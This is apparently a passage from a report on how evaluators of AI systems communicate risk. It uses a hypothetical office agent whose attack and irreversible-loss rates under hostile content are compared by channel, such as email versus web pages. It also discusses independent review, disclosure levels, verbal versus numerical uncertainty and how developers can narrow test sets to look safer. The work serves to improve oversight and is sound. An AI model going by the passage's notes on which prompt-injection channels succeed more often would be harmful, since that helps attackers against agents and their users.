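The value of such a review depends on the reviewers' access and independence. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's August report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that the reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report and that Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. These disclosures let readers judge how much weight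 to give the review. Anthropic has since begun to give a METR team employee-like access.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators test a developer's specific safety claims and publish the results. This would suit the office agent because an evaluator with access to the logs could confirm that hostile content remained below 1.1% of tasks, without the developer having to publish anything else about its customers' work.

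ISED suggests different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for developers, who may need a full account of each weakness to fix it. Publishing the average success rate of attacks on the office agent, 0.5%, would help attackers very little, since they can buy a copy of the agent and practise on it. A finding that attacks by email succeed ten times as often as attacks through web pages would save them work. Before publishing that finding, the evaluator should give it to the developer immediately, and also to customers who can block suspicious emails.

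ISED also recommends keeping some test data private so that developers can't train models on all of it. The evaluator can still publish the counts and describe how they made the tests.

### How people read ranges and words

Words are a poor substitute for numerical probabilities, as experiments on climate reports show. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines "very unlikely", for example, as a probability of at most 10%. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked people what probabilities such terms conveyed in sentences from a report. The answers tended to be less extreme than the IPCC's definitions, but were closer to those definitions when the sentence included the numerical range.

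Verbal scales also have too few categories for rare failures. The lowest category on the IPCC's scale, "exceptionally unlikely", covers every probability up to 1%. An irreversible loss on any one of the office agent's tasks would get that label at a rate of 0.25, 29 or 500 per 100,000, the last of which was observed with hostile content. At any of these rates, at least one loss in ten million tasks is practically certain. Evaluators who describe a probability in words therefore also need to give a number and a unit of exposure.

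Readers also misunderstand numerical ranges. In *At Home on the Range?*, Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory (2015) found that some people treat all values in a range as equally likely, while others imagine a bell curve. More people imagine a bell curve when the range comes with a best estimate.

The office agent's range comes without probabilities, so neither interpretation fits it. Printing the nominal rate of 1.08 beside the range could make that rate look like the most likely value. Readers may also take "up to 29 failures per 100,000" as a forecast. It would be clearer to write "29 per 100,000 if hostile content reaches 5% of tasks and unfamiliar tools reach 20%", so that readers can judge whether those conditions are likely.

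*The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports experiments, including one on the BBC News website, in which numerical ranges lowered people's trust in the figures and their source only slightly. Vague verbal statements of uncertainty lowered it more. This is some reassurance for evaluators who worry that ranges make them look incompetent, but the experiments concerned facts such as unemployment figures, so they are weaker evidence about ranges as wide as the office agent's.

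### Evaluators who choose a convenient set

A developer can lower the upper rate by choosing a narrower set. Reducing the ceiling on hostile content from 5% to 1% lowers the office agent's upper rate from 29 to 9, with no extra trials or safeguards. ISED asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer. Readers can learn about the motive from this disclosure, but not whether the ceiling is too low.

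It would help if the evaluator recorded the set and the reasons for its limits before seeing the test results. People with no stake in the release could also propose their own limits. After release, the developer should publish the actual shares so that readers can check whether this evaluator's ceilings tend to be correct. A standard report template would make omissions easier to notice, although ISED cautions that rigid formats can encourage gaming.

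The break-even share avoids the ceiling, but a developer can raise it from 1.1% to 2.1%, and so make full release look safer, by valuing an irreversible loss at 5,000 tasks instead of 10,000. The customers whose files are at risk are better placed than the developer to set that value.
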